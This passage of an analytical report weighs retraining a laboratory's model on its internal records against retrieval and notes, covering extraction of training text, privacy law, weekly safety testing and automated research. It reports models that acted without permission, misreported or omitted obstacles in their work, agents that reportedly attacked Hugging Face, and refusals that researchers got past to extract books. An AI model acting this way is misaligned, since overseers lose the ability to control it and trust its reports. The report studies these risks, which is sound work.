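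Cartridges also damaged the model's general knowledge less than LoRA adapters did. As the team made the adapters larger, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. Enlarging a cartridge by a similar amount lowered it only to 54.3%. Cartridges can be combined without further training. When the team loaded one for Pepsi's annual report and another for AMD's, the model could answer questions that needed both reports.

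Training a cartridge for a model with eight billion weights takes about half an hour on eight H100s, or four GPU-hours. At the rate assumed for the retraining loop, such a model reads 100,000 tokens in roughly ten seconds on one GPU, so training the cartridge takes about as much GPU time as 1,400 readings. But the cartridge also saves memory on every later question, which a cached reading does not.

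A laboratory could train one cartridge per project overnight, when its GPUs are less busy, and rebuild only that cartridge when the project's records change. The laboratory would still need new cartridges for every new model, and a cartridge is no better than retrained weights at showing where a fact came from.

### The case for notes and the case for weights

The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that AI agents can do without changes to the weights for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that every later session will read, and detailed documentation that later sessions can open when they need it. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half lasts

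500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then, a new version of the model may be available that can compress the old memories and may have a larger context window. The author made up these numbers to show how much room there is, and thinks 1,000 tokens per task is generous because most memories could be pointers to the documentation.

The author blames today's poor results on models writing bad notes. To write a useful note, an agent has to work out what it knows that a fresh session won't. The author suggests teaching this skill with reinforcement learning. An agent would finish a task and write its notes, a new session would attempt another task with them, and the reward would depend on both results, with a penalty for length. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated, so that models learn when to ignore a note. The author has not tested the scheme.

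This could work well within one project. The faulty-file team's notes would need only one sentence about the old script. But the author has one deployment in mind, and a large laboratory has thousands of people and agents writing at once. Their memories would fill a shared context window within days, so somebody would have to decide which sessions get which notes, and the agent preparing the larger comparison might not get the one about the old script.

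Commenters on the post object that notes can't replace practice. A model that reads the rules of chess and some sample games won't then play like a grandmaster. One commenter expects the same limit to apply to a project's new theory and to tacit skills that nobody can usefully write down. The author replies that an agent can read about 100,000 words a second, compared with a person's ten, which makes reading notes more like remembering. Speed helps with facts, but it doesn't answer the objection about skill. C3 AI's result with a single search suggests that the objection has some merit.

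On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, argue for training knowledge into a model's weights. Their most persuasive point is that retrieval depends on knowing what to ask. Biderman calls this the hard part, and Lin adds that a search can't produce a connection nobody asked about, such as a colleague's new project resembling an old one. File 23 is an example of this problem. Training could give an agent a reason to look into the old script, though the agent would still have to connect the script with the file. A simpler remedy would be to attach the warning to the files themselves, so that any agent opening one sees it.

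Biderman also says that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models use 100,000, but he gives no measurements. The saving is plausible for questions about people and priorities when the answers are scattered across many documents. If agents ask such questions constantly, training would soon pass the break-even point. The founders don't want to abolish retrieval. Biderman says that deciding what a model should learn and what it should look up is an unsolved problem, and he admits that facts which keep changing are hard to put into weights.

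### Training for conventions, retrieval for current facts

*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) proposes fine-tuning for stable core knowledge and style and retrieval for whatever changes, which fits most of this evidence. An AI laboratory would then train its model on its programming framework, its build rules, the usual form of its experiments and the names of its main datasets and tools. Agents need these in almost every session, so training on them is soon worth the effort, and they change slowly enough for quarterly or weekly retraining to keep up. Warnings, results of recent runs and exceptions to the usual rules would stay in the archive, where people can correct them and agents can cite them. Notes would hold the state of an unfinished task.

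Training can also improve retrieval. A model that knows the laboratory's vocabulary will choose better search terms. By practising on old cases, it can also learn to check a file's history before using it, or to look for a reason before deleting an odd line.

What the model learned in training will sometimes differ from the documents it retrieves. For example, its weights may contain last year's way of loading data when a document describes the new one. The laboratory would have to train the model to follow the newer record, using examples in which its memory is out of date. Otherwise the model could make poorer use of the passages it retrieves, as the trained models did in the news test.

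A fact can also start in the search index and be trained into the model later. The engineer's warning would go into the index on the day she wrote it. If search logs showed agents reading it dozens of times a day, and nobody had corrected it for a few months, the laboratory could expand it and include it in the next round of training. If somebody repaired the script's other files before then, the laboratory would only have to update the record.

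## What would the loop do to secrecy, privacy and safety testing?

A search index can check each reader's permissions before it returns a document, but a model's weights have no such check, so training a model on a record could expose it to anyone who can use the model. The hypothetical laboratory's archive, for example, shows which of the three training recipes won the comparison. If the laboratory sold access to a model trained on that archive, a competitor could ask about the recipes and skip weeks of experiments.

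### Why a laboratory might keep two lines of models

Trade secret law generally protects information only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Letting the public question a model that has learned the secrets would endanger both conditions. Google keeps its internal coding models to itself because of trade secrets, according to heise online.

A laboratory in the same position would probably maintain two lines of models, one for its own staff that is trained on its records and one for customers that is not. The two could share almost all of their pretraining and split just before the internal records are added, much as GfG branched off from an unfinished version of Gemini. After the split, the laboratory would have to pay for post-training, repairs and testing twice.

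If the internal model serves as a teacher for the public one and writes its training text, it may include secrets in that text. On-policy distillation is safer because it rarely teaches a fact that the student wouldn't produce by itself. Some risk remains, since the teacher would score a correct guess at a secret higher than a wrong one.

### How much training text can people get back out?

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce them. The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The chance that it does is the product of those 50 tokens' probabilities.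 If each token has a probability of 99%, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At 90% it is only 0.5%, but someone who tries 100 times still has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers had extracted training text from language models by 2021, and from an early version of ChatGPT by 2023. In 2025 a team recovered whole books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models, which have safeguards against this. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around refusals first for Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, and most attempts on the eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less.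 They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

Unlike a famous book, which appears on the internet many times, a chat message appears in a laboratory's archive once. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the research institute Ai2, reports a test closer to the laboratory's situation. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents it had trained on three times, and let it continue each opening ten times. The model came close to the original text for 1.6% of the documents. A model that had never trained on them did so for 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation.

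That second figure matters because a model can match a text without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes cases in which capable models reproduce text from outside their training data as often as text from inside it, because they copy from the prompt. If the difference of 1.5 percentage points held for a million internal documents, people could extract about 15,000 of them if they had the opening words of each. Outsiders seldom have those words, though they might guess the standard heading of an incident report.

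Tests that check whether the model repeats its training text word for word miss most of the retraining loop's risk. The laboratory expands its records so that the model can answer questions about them in any wording, and a competitor who wants to know which recipe won doesn't need the original message. The model may also reveal the secret without being asked, since Slocum and colleagues found that models bring up claims they were trained on where those claims aren't relevant.

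### One set of weights for every reader

Secrecy also matters inside the laboratory. Staff are not allowed to read each other's performance reviews, and a project team may keep its results private until it has checked them. When Meta found that its recordings of employees were accessible across the company, it could restrict access to the data. If a model had already been trained on the recordings, Meta could have cut off access to what the model had learned only by withdrawing it from everyone.

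Let A(u) be the set of records that user u may read. If every user may ask the model anything, the laboratory can safely train it only on records that all of them may read:

training data ⊆ A(u₁) ∩ A(u₂) ∩ … ∩ A(uₙ).

Suppose that 40% of the archive is open to all staff and each of 12 projects keeps another 5% to itself. A shared model can learn only from the open 40%, while a single search index can serve 45% to somebody who works on one project and 55% to somebody who works on three.

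The laboratory could train the model to refuse questions about restricted records, but Ahmed and colleagues got past the refusals of two commercial models. Agents are another way records could leak. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, and the company watches for sensitive data going to unauthorised destinations. An agent that relies on retrieval can leak only the internal records it has read during the task, whereas one trained on the archive has that knowledge in every task, even unrelated ones.

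### What the remedies cost

Filtering the archive is the simplest remedy. Programs can recognise passwords and identity numbers by their format, but a message about an unsuccessful recipe looks like any other remark about an experiment. A filter strict enough to catch such messages would also remove much of the material researchers find useful.

A laboratory could also train a separate adapter for each team and load it only for that team's members. Adapters take up little storage, but the one Thinking Machines tried learned less than full training did. Separate adapters also keep useful knowledge from reaching other teams. For example, if the agent preparing the larger comparison works for a different team from the engineer's, it won't have the adapter that learned about the old script.

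FlexOlmo takes the same idea further by giving each owner of data a full expert in a mixture-of-experts model:

1. Ai2 trains a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each owner adds a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one, and trains it on private data together with its entry in the router. The rest of the model stays frozen, so that all the experts learn to work with the same partner.
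3. The owners hand over their experts but not their data, and Ai2 joins the experts into one model.
4. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert and its router entry. This removes the influence of that owner's data completely, without further training.

Adding experts for mathematics, code and educational text raised the average score on 24 tests from 36.9 to 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, using twice as much computing. Keeping the data separate preserved about three quarters of the gain from pooling it. With an equal computing budget, the pooled model trained on only half the data and scored 46.3. Leaving out an expert for news made the model worse at writing news and changed little else. The extraction rate for the mathematical documents was 0.7% in the combined model, less than half the rate for a model trained on that data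 alone.

A version of the joined model with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to run as an ordinary model of the original size. Shi and colleagues used existing datasets as stand-ins for private ones, and trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. The hypothetical laboratory, with its 10 billion tokens a day, would produce that much in five days. An expert could therefore represent a department, but an average one of the laboratory's 2,000 employees would need 27 years to produce enough tokens to train one.

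Repeated training could leak restricted information into the shared model, a risk that the FlexOlmo tests did not cover. An agent with access to a restricted expert may summarize restricted information in an open chat thread, and the next round would then train the shared model on that summary. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to give each transcript the restrictions of every expert used to produce it. After a few rounds, much of the new material might be too restricted to share.

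For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. For any set S of possible trained models, it guarantees that

P(S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it) + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. The guarantee works against the loop's purpose. If the warning about the old script appears in only one message, and training comes out almost the same with or without that message, the model can't reliably learn the warning.

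### Deleting one person's records

Suppose the engineer leaves the laboratory and asks it to delete her messages, including one in which she blamed a migraine for not spotting the fault sooner. Removing them from a search index takes minutes. Removing them from the weights is much harder because of how training works. At each step, the training program calculates

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg(wₜ, bₜ),

where wₜ stands for the current weights, bₜ for the next batch of text, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. If the message was in batch 500, it changed the weights at that step, and every later gradient depended on the changed weights. No separate part of the model holds the message, so nobody can subtract it.

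The only sure way to remove the message is to return to a checkpoint from before step 500 and repeat the training without it. Approximate methods train the finished model to stop producing the information. Shi and colleagues say developers have limited ability to remove the effect of particular data after training. A laboratory would find it hard to prove that no trace remained. The laboratory would also have to find the texts it had generated from the message, the agent transcripts that repeated the message, and any later model that learned from an earlier one.

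In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an employee's commits, chat messages and recorded keystrokes. The employer needs a legal basis for using them. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. An employer could claim a legitimate interest instead, but it would have to weigh that interest against the effects on its staff, who have a right to object. It would also have to consider whether training a model is compatible with its original purpose in collecting the messages. Health information, such as the remark about the migraine, has stricter protection.

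Employees can demand that their employer erase their data in some cases, such as when the employer no longer needs it or when they successfully object to its use, though there are exceptions. The employer normally has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. A laboratory that retrained from a clean checkpoint every quarter would struggle to meet even the three-month limit, because each training round takes weeks.

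It is less clear whether the weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its anonymity depends partly on how likely people are to extract the data. A laboratory would struggle to claim anonymity for a model it had trained to recall who found which fault. It could replace names with job titles before training, but then its agents couldn't tell anyone whom to ask about the script. Keeping personal information in the search index is safer than training the model on it.

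### Testing a model that changes every week

Every round also produces an untested model, and a model can improve in one respect while becoming less safe in another. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model less than a month old. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new version was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but more likely to act without permission and misreport what it had done.

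The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's account of its tests on the next version. OpenAI found that the two new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to prompts designed to get around refusals, a problem OpenAI only partly corrected. These updates were probably much larger than a week's training on internal records, but a laboratory that relied on refusals to protect those records would have to check in every round that the refusals still worked.

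OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests, some by outside organisations, of deception, obedience to restrictions, unplanned communication between agents, resistance to manipulation and dangerous capabilities. A laboratory that retrains its model every few days can't repeat all of them each time, so it needs either faster tests or a rule about which changes require the full set.

OpenAI has worked on faster tests since at least *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced automated tests to keep up with more frequent updates. After safety incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests. But more tests produce more false alarms. If a laboratory runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of failing a sound model, the chance of at least one false alarm is

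1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

False alarms would then stop a weekly loop in most weeks. More lenient tests would avoid this but miss more real faults. If each weekly version had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such version in a year would be about 41%. Internal records may also describe how the laboratory tests its models.

A rule about retesting has to define which changes matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a new risk assessment when the company has good reason to think that the old justification no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed a model's capabilities. Releasing an updated model can trigger lighter tests. Every six months, the company also decides whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. No update is needed if the capabilities have not materially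 changed.

This suits occasional releases better than a loop, where small changes add up. An agent that got 1% better at something dangerous every week would be about 30% better after six months, even though no single week's change would count as material.

OpenAI has also proposed tying checks to fixed limits on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article from a Greek news site, describes a plan in which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass such a limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

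perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare values of the measure and that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training on internal records would cause another problem, because it makes a model much better at predicting the laboratory's own documents but hardly changes its predictions of general text. An agent could therefore learn a great deal about the laboratory's systems without coming near a limit based on general text.

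### Rules for models that never leave the laboratory

Most safety rules apply when a company releases a model, but the loop's main product would stay inside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is an exception, because it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with this law. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It addresses severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A model that revealed performance reviews would fall far below that threshold.

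In September 2026 OpenAI went further, arguing in a set of early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI developers can't yet match those industries' rigour.

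According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. If three of them each spent half a day on every weekly round, the reviews would take a combined 78 working days a year. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers. This would be essential in a loop, where a faulty version's transcripts become training material for its successors. It would also help the laboratory find copies of a former employee's messages.

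The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. So they would not apply to a round that trained a model on documents by next-token prediction alone. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and monitoring of all internal deployments that involve tools. OpenAI says its requirements slow releases.

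A laboratory might reduce the burden by writing one safety case for a whole series of updates. The case would specify which kinds of records may go in, how long training may last and which tests each version must pass. It could also limit how far the model's predictions may shift, using the measure that predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Updates within these limits would go ahead after quick tests, and other updates would need a full review. However, a small average shift can hide a large change on a few rare prompts. No company has published a safety case of this kind.

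Outside checks are slower still. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic plans a general risk report every three to six months. In a weekly loop, 13 to 26 versions would pass between reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, and the first assessments will focus on models in training and internal use.

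Secrecy conflicts directly with safety testing here, because anyone who can freely question a model trained on the archive can learn the archive's contents. The laboratory would therefore have to trust its assessors as much as its senior staff. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Training a model on more secrets may mean that more of the evidence about its safety has to stay unpublished.

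## Would the loop make fully automated AI research arrive sooner?

Retraining on internal records would make a laboratory's secrets less secure and require a great deal of testing, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit is large. The largest possible benefit is an earlier start for fully automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results without human help. The loop would lead to this only if agents still need people mainly because the agents don't know the project, and several researchers doubt that this is the main reason.

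### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel (2025) thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures, and less because of raw intelligence. He compares correcting a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, he argues, however good the notes became. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025.

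In his December 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between workplaces and from day to day, so it isn't worth building a training pipeline for each. The retraining loop partly avoids this objection because one pipeline handles the whole archive. But the model would learn the biologist's skill only if the archive contained enough slides she had labelled.

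Patel expects gradual progress. He thinks laboratories will get early versions of continual learning to work and rivals will soon copy them, but human-level learning may take another five to ten years. He also rejects the idea that laboratories can automate AI research first and leave the learning problem to the automated researchers, because he finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades.

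### The case that agents can manage without it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, Transformer reported. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he also questioned how much agents need it, saying that Claude Code's unfamiliarity with a codebase is not among users' main complaints.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as a memory. Amodei answered that a model that reads the codebase learns in one session what takes a new employee six months. AI research falls somewhere between programming and Patel's other examples. In the faulty-file example, the codebase holds only part of what the agent needs.

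Complaints are also a poor guide to what slows people down. A researcher who explains the project's history at the start of every session may regard that as part of the job and not complain about it. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt more productive when they used AI on codebases they knew well, but were about 20% less productive. This could be because the models lacked context that the developers had, or because of other weaknesses in the models then available. Amodei said the productivity gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous.

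Amodei thinks that pretraining, reinforcement learning and what models learn from their context windows may be enough for most of what he expects from AI. He also sees a good chance that someone will solve continual learning within a year or two, perhaps just by making context windows longer. Patel objected that windows had stayed roughly the same size for about two years and that models use very long ones less well. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* is more optimistic, reporting that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year and that models have become much better at using them. It suggests that long contexts could help AI systems learn from mistakes and develop research intuitions.

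A long context window might hold one project's history but not a whole laboratory's. The hypothetical laboratory produces 10 billion tokens of records a day, enough to fill a million-token window every nine seconds. A window 30 times as large would hold about four minutes' worth. Unless the knowledge is already in the model's weights, something still has to choose which records go into the window.

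Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. Transformer quotes his view that laboratories only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the solution will lead to a new type of AI. If he is right, a laboratory would do better to spend its effort on the next general model than on retraining on its archive.

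Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two in a comment under Patel's essay. He agrees that learning on the job is very useful, but thinks something else limits AI at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents did worse than programmers who were given three hours for a task, and he attributed this to confusion and poor skill as agents. Years of experience at a company would explain little of the gap on such a short task. Agents now manage much longer tasks, so missing context may matter more than it did then.

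Greenblatt also says that models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well, and that they learn less from each attempt. The retraining loop works around both weaknesses without fixing them. It compensates for learning less from each attempt by giving the model many versions of each lesson, and it relies on whoever filters the records to judge which work went well.

### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

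Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more specific than Amodei. Transformer quotes him as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In May 2026, Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI lags furthest behind people. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, still calls it a huge missing capability. Agents then relied on text files that software inserted into their context, often clumsily. By these accounts, the forecast had not come true by late summer.

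The answer depends partly on what counts as continual learning. Cursor was already updating a model's weights several times a day based on its users' reactions, which is a limited form of learning from use. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom considers a loop in which Anthropic trains its next model each month on successful Claude Code transcripts. He accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it is continual learning.

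Other researchers are trying to build models that update some of their own weights as they read. Google's Titans and Hope designs do this, and either could make a separate retraining loop unnecessary if it worked at full scale. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights, and the largest model trained from scratch with the Hope design had 1.3 billion. Both are far smaller than the models that laboratories use as research agents.

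### The daily updates in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a model that never stops training. In January 2027, a fictional company, OpenBrain, starts updating the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three huge data centres run copies of Agent-2 to produce training data, and two more update the weights.

This loop repeats daily, but the training differs from that in the faulty-file example. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on filtered synthetic data, recordings of people paid to carry out long tasks, and reinforcement learning on games, coding problems and research tasks. The passage doesn't mention the company's chat threads or the logs of its abandoned experiments. This training would make Agent-2 better at research in general, but it wouldn't cover the old conversion script.

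In the story, OpenBrain's next model gets its knowledge of a particular company from a long-term memory made of vectors, and all the agents at a company can share some of these memory banks. This is closer to the trained caches of Eyuboglu and colleagues than to retraining, because the knowledge stays outside the weights.

The scenario's co-writer who commented on Patel's essay gave even odds that flexible learning on the job would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first. Research would then speed up so much that ideas that might otherwise have come in 2032 would come within the same year. On this view, automated research leads to continual learning, and the loop is only a rough early version of it. Greenblatt similarly expects AI research to be fully automated before AI can learn from as few examples as the best people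 do. Patel objected to this order of events in December.

### A prerequisite or a time saver

The loop could make fully automated AI research arrive sooner, either by supplying an ability that full automation requires or just by saving time on the research that leads to it.

If full automation needs several abilities, it has to wait for the last of them:

arrival = max(T_context, T_judgement, T_reliability, …),

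where each T is the year in which agents become good enough at that ability. Suppose that without the loop they would learn enough about their projects by 2032, and that with it they would do so by 2028. If their research judgement isn't good enough until 2031, full automation comes one year earlier, not four. If judgement takes until 2034, the loop removes an obstacle that wasn't holding anything up. Judgement may well come last, since Kirgis and colleagues found it poor even in agents that were good engineers.

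The time saved follows Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned to Patel. The parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If missing context causes a share f of a project's total time, removing all of it makes the project faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

A hypothetical project takes 100 days, all of them human work, and people spend 30 of those days giving agents context they lack or fixing the mistakes that result. If the loop removed all 30, the project would take 70 days and run about 1.4 times as fast. The table changes one assumption at a time. In the rows with experiments, 40 of the 100 days are spent waiting for results, and missing context takes up 30% of the remaining 60 days of human work, or 18 days.

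| Project | Days without the loop | Days with the loop | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human work | 100 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 40 days of experiments | 100 | 82 | 1.22 |
| The same, but the loop removes only half of the context problem | 100 | 91 | 1.10 |
| 40 days of experiments, and agents do the other human work ten times as fast | 62.2 | 44.2 | 1.41 |
| No experiments, and agents do the other human work ten times as fast | 37 | 7 | 5.29 |

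These figures include savings that search and written notes would achieve without the loop. In the first row, if search and notes already saved 20 of the 30 days, the project would take 80 days without the loop and 70 with it, a speed-up of only 1.14. The modest rise in submitted changes in the GfG experiment also suggests that the gain is small at present.

The last two rows show how Patel and Amodei could both be right. While agents still do much of the other work slowly or badly, missing context causes a small share of the delay and few people complain about it. Once agents do that work quickly, the same number of days spent explaining the project makes up most of the remaining time. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before. At that stage a laboratory would gain more from better general models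 than from better memory, but the relative benefit of better memory would grow as the models improved.

A faster project doesn't bring the date of full automation forward by the same proportion. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which the loop wouldn't increase. Suppose full automation is three years away at the present pace, and the loop makes research on algorithms 1.22 times as fast from the first day. Overall progress would then be

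0.5 + 0.5 × 1.22 = 1.11

times as fast, and the three years would shrink to about 32 months. With a research speed-up of 1.10, the laboratory would save less than two months. The real saving could be larger, because better models arrive sooner and speed up the remaining work, or smaller, because the laboratory needs time to build the loop and test each version.

### What the laboratories' automation figures can show

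In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

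The loop's value depends on why researchers intervene. A researcher might tell an agent that the old script's files are suspect, which the agent could have learned through search or training. She might also stop it from dropping a good idea too early, or approve an expensive run that she doesn't want any agent to start alone. Suppose 55% of tasks need a person, each for a single reason, and in 30% of those cases the reason is missing context. A perfect loop would reduce the share of tasks that need a person to about 39%. A laboratory could replace these invented numbers with real ones by having its researchers record why they step in each time, and those notes would also be useful training material.

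Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. If the increase is even roughly accurate, either missing context was not the main obstacle in that quarter of the work or Anthropic found a way around it. Agents probably first took over the tasks that required the least knowledge of a project's past, such as those with clear instructions and quick tests. The remaining work may therefore depend more on context.

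The records should also become more complete as agents take over the research. People can decide to abandon a run in a conversation that nobody records, but agents have to exchange messages, which the laboratory can keep. *AI 2027* describes a possible future in which models think in long lists of numbers and researchers have to ask them to translate. An archive of those thoughts would be complete, but nobody could easily check it for mistakes before the next round of training.

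### Data for research that nobody has done before

The loop may help more by supplying examples of research than by supplying facts about a laboratory's projects. Forethought thinks that shortages of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but much less material demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning on some tasks does little to improve performance on others, a laboratory may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job. Forethought suggests recording researchers' screens or constructing practice tasks for each part.

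Practice tasks work less well for research than for programming. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be easy to check and also "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it at once on identical copies. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to a codebase. They could also each try to rescue a training run that failed on its third day, but checking their fixes might take a thousand runs of several days each. Training on the archive avoids many of these runs because it contains the results of experiments the laboratory has already run, but the archive can't show what would have happened if a researcher had chosen differently.

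Forethought identifies another problem that would begin once AI could do as much research as a laboratory's human staff. Models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists yet. The laboratory could add a report on the method to the next model's training data, but Forethought expects this to help much less than it seems, because models need to see an idea used in many different settings. It calls the extra effort needed to make up for the missing material a "paradigm tax".

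The retraining loop is one way of dealing with this tax. Teaching the facts about the new method would take little compute. If there were 50 facts and each took five million tokens of expanded text, the total would be 250 million tokens, or 2.5% of the hypothetical laboratory's daily records. Teaching skill in using the method would take more. Forethought suggests that AI could generate millions of examples of new techniques in use. A million transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would come to 100 billion tokens, and training on them once would take about 21,000 GPU-hours at the rate assumed earlier. Running the experiments in those transcripts could take far more compute than the training.

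Forethought thinks retraining would slow each step of progress by a similar proportion, so progress could still accelerate. If three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months without retraining, and retraining makes each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if retraining and the difficulty of producing better-than-human training data together made the whole process take more than twice as long.

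The loop might therefore do more to sustain fully automated research than to make it arrive sooner. Before full automation, agents work mostly with methods that the public literature explains, and they can look up much of what they don't know about a project. After full automation, the laboratory's own records would be the only source on the methods its agents had invented. If the laboratory had no good way to train on those records, it might avoid promising new methods because its models handled the old ones better.
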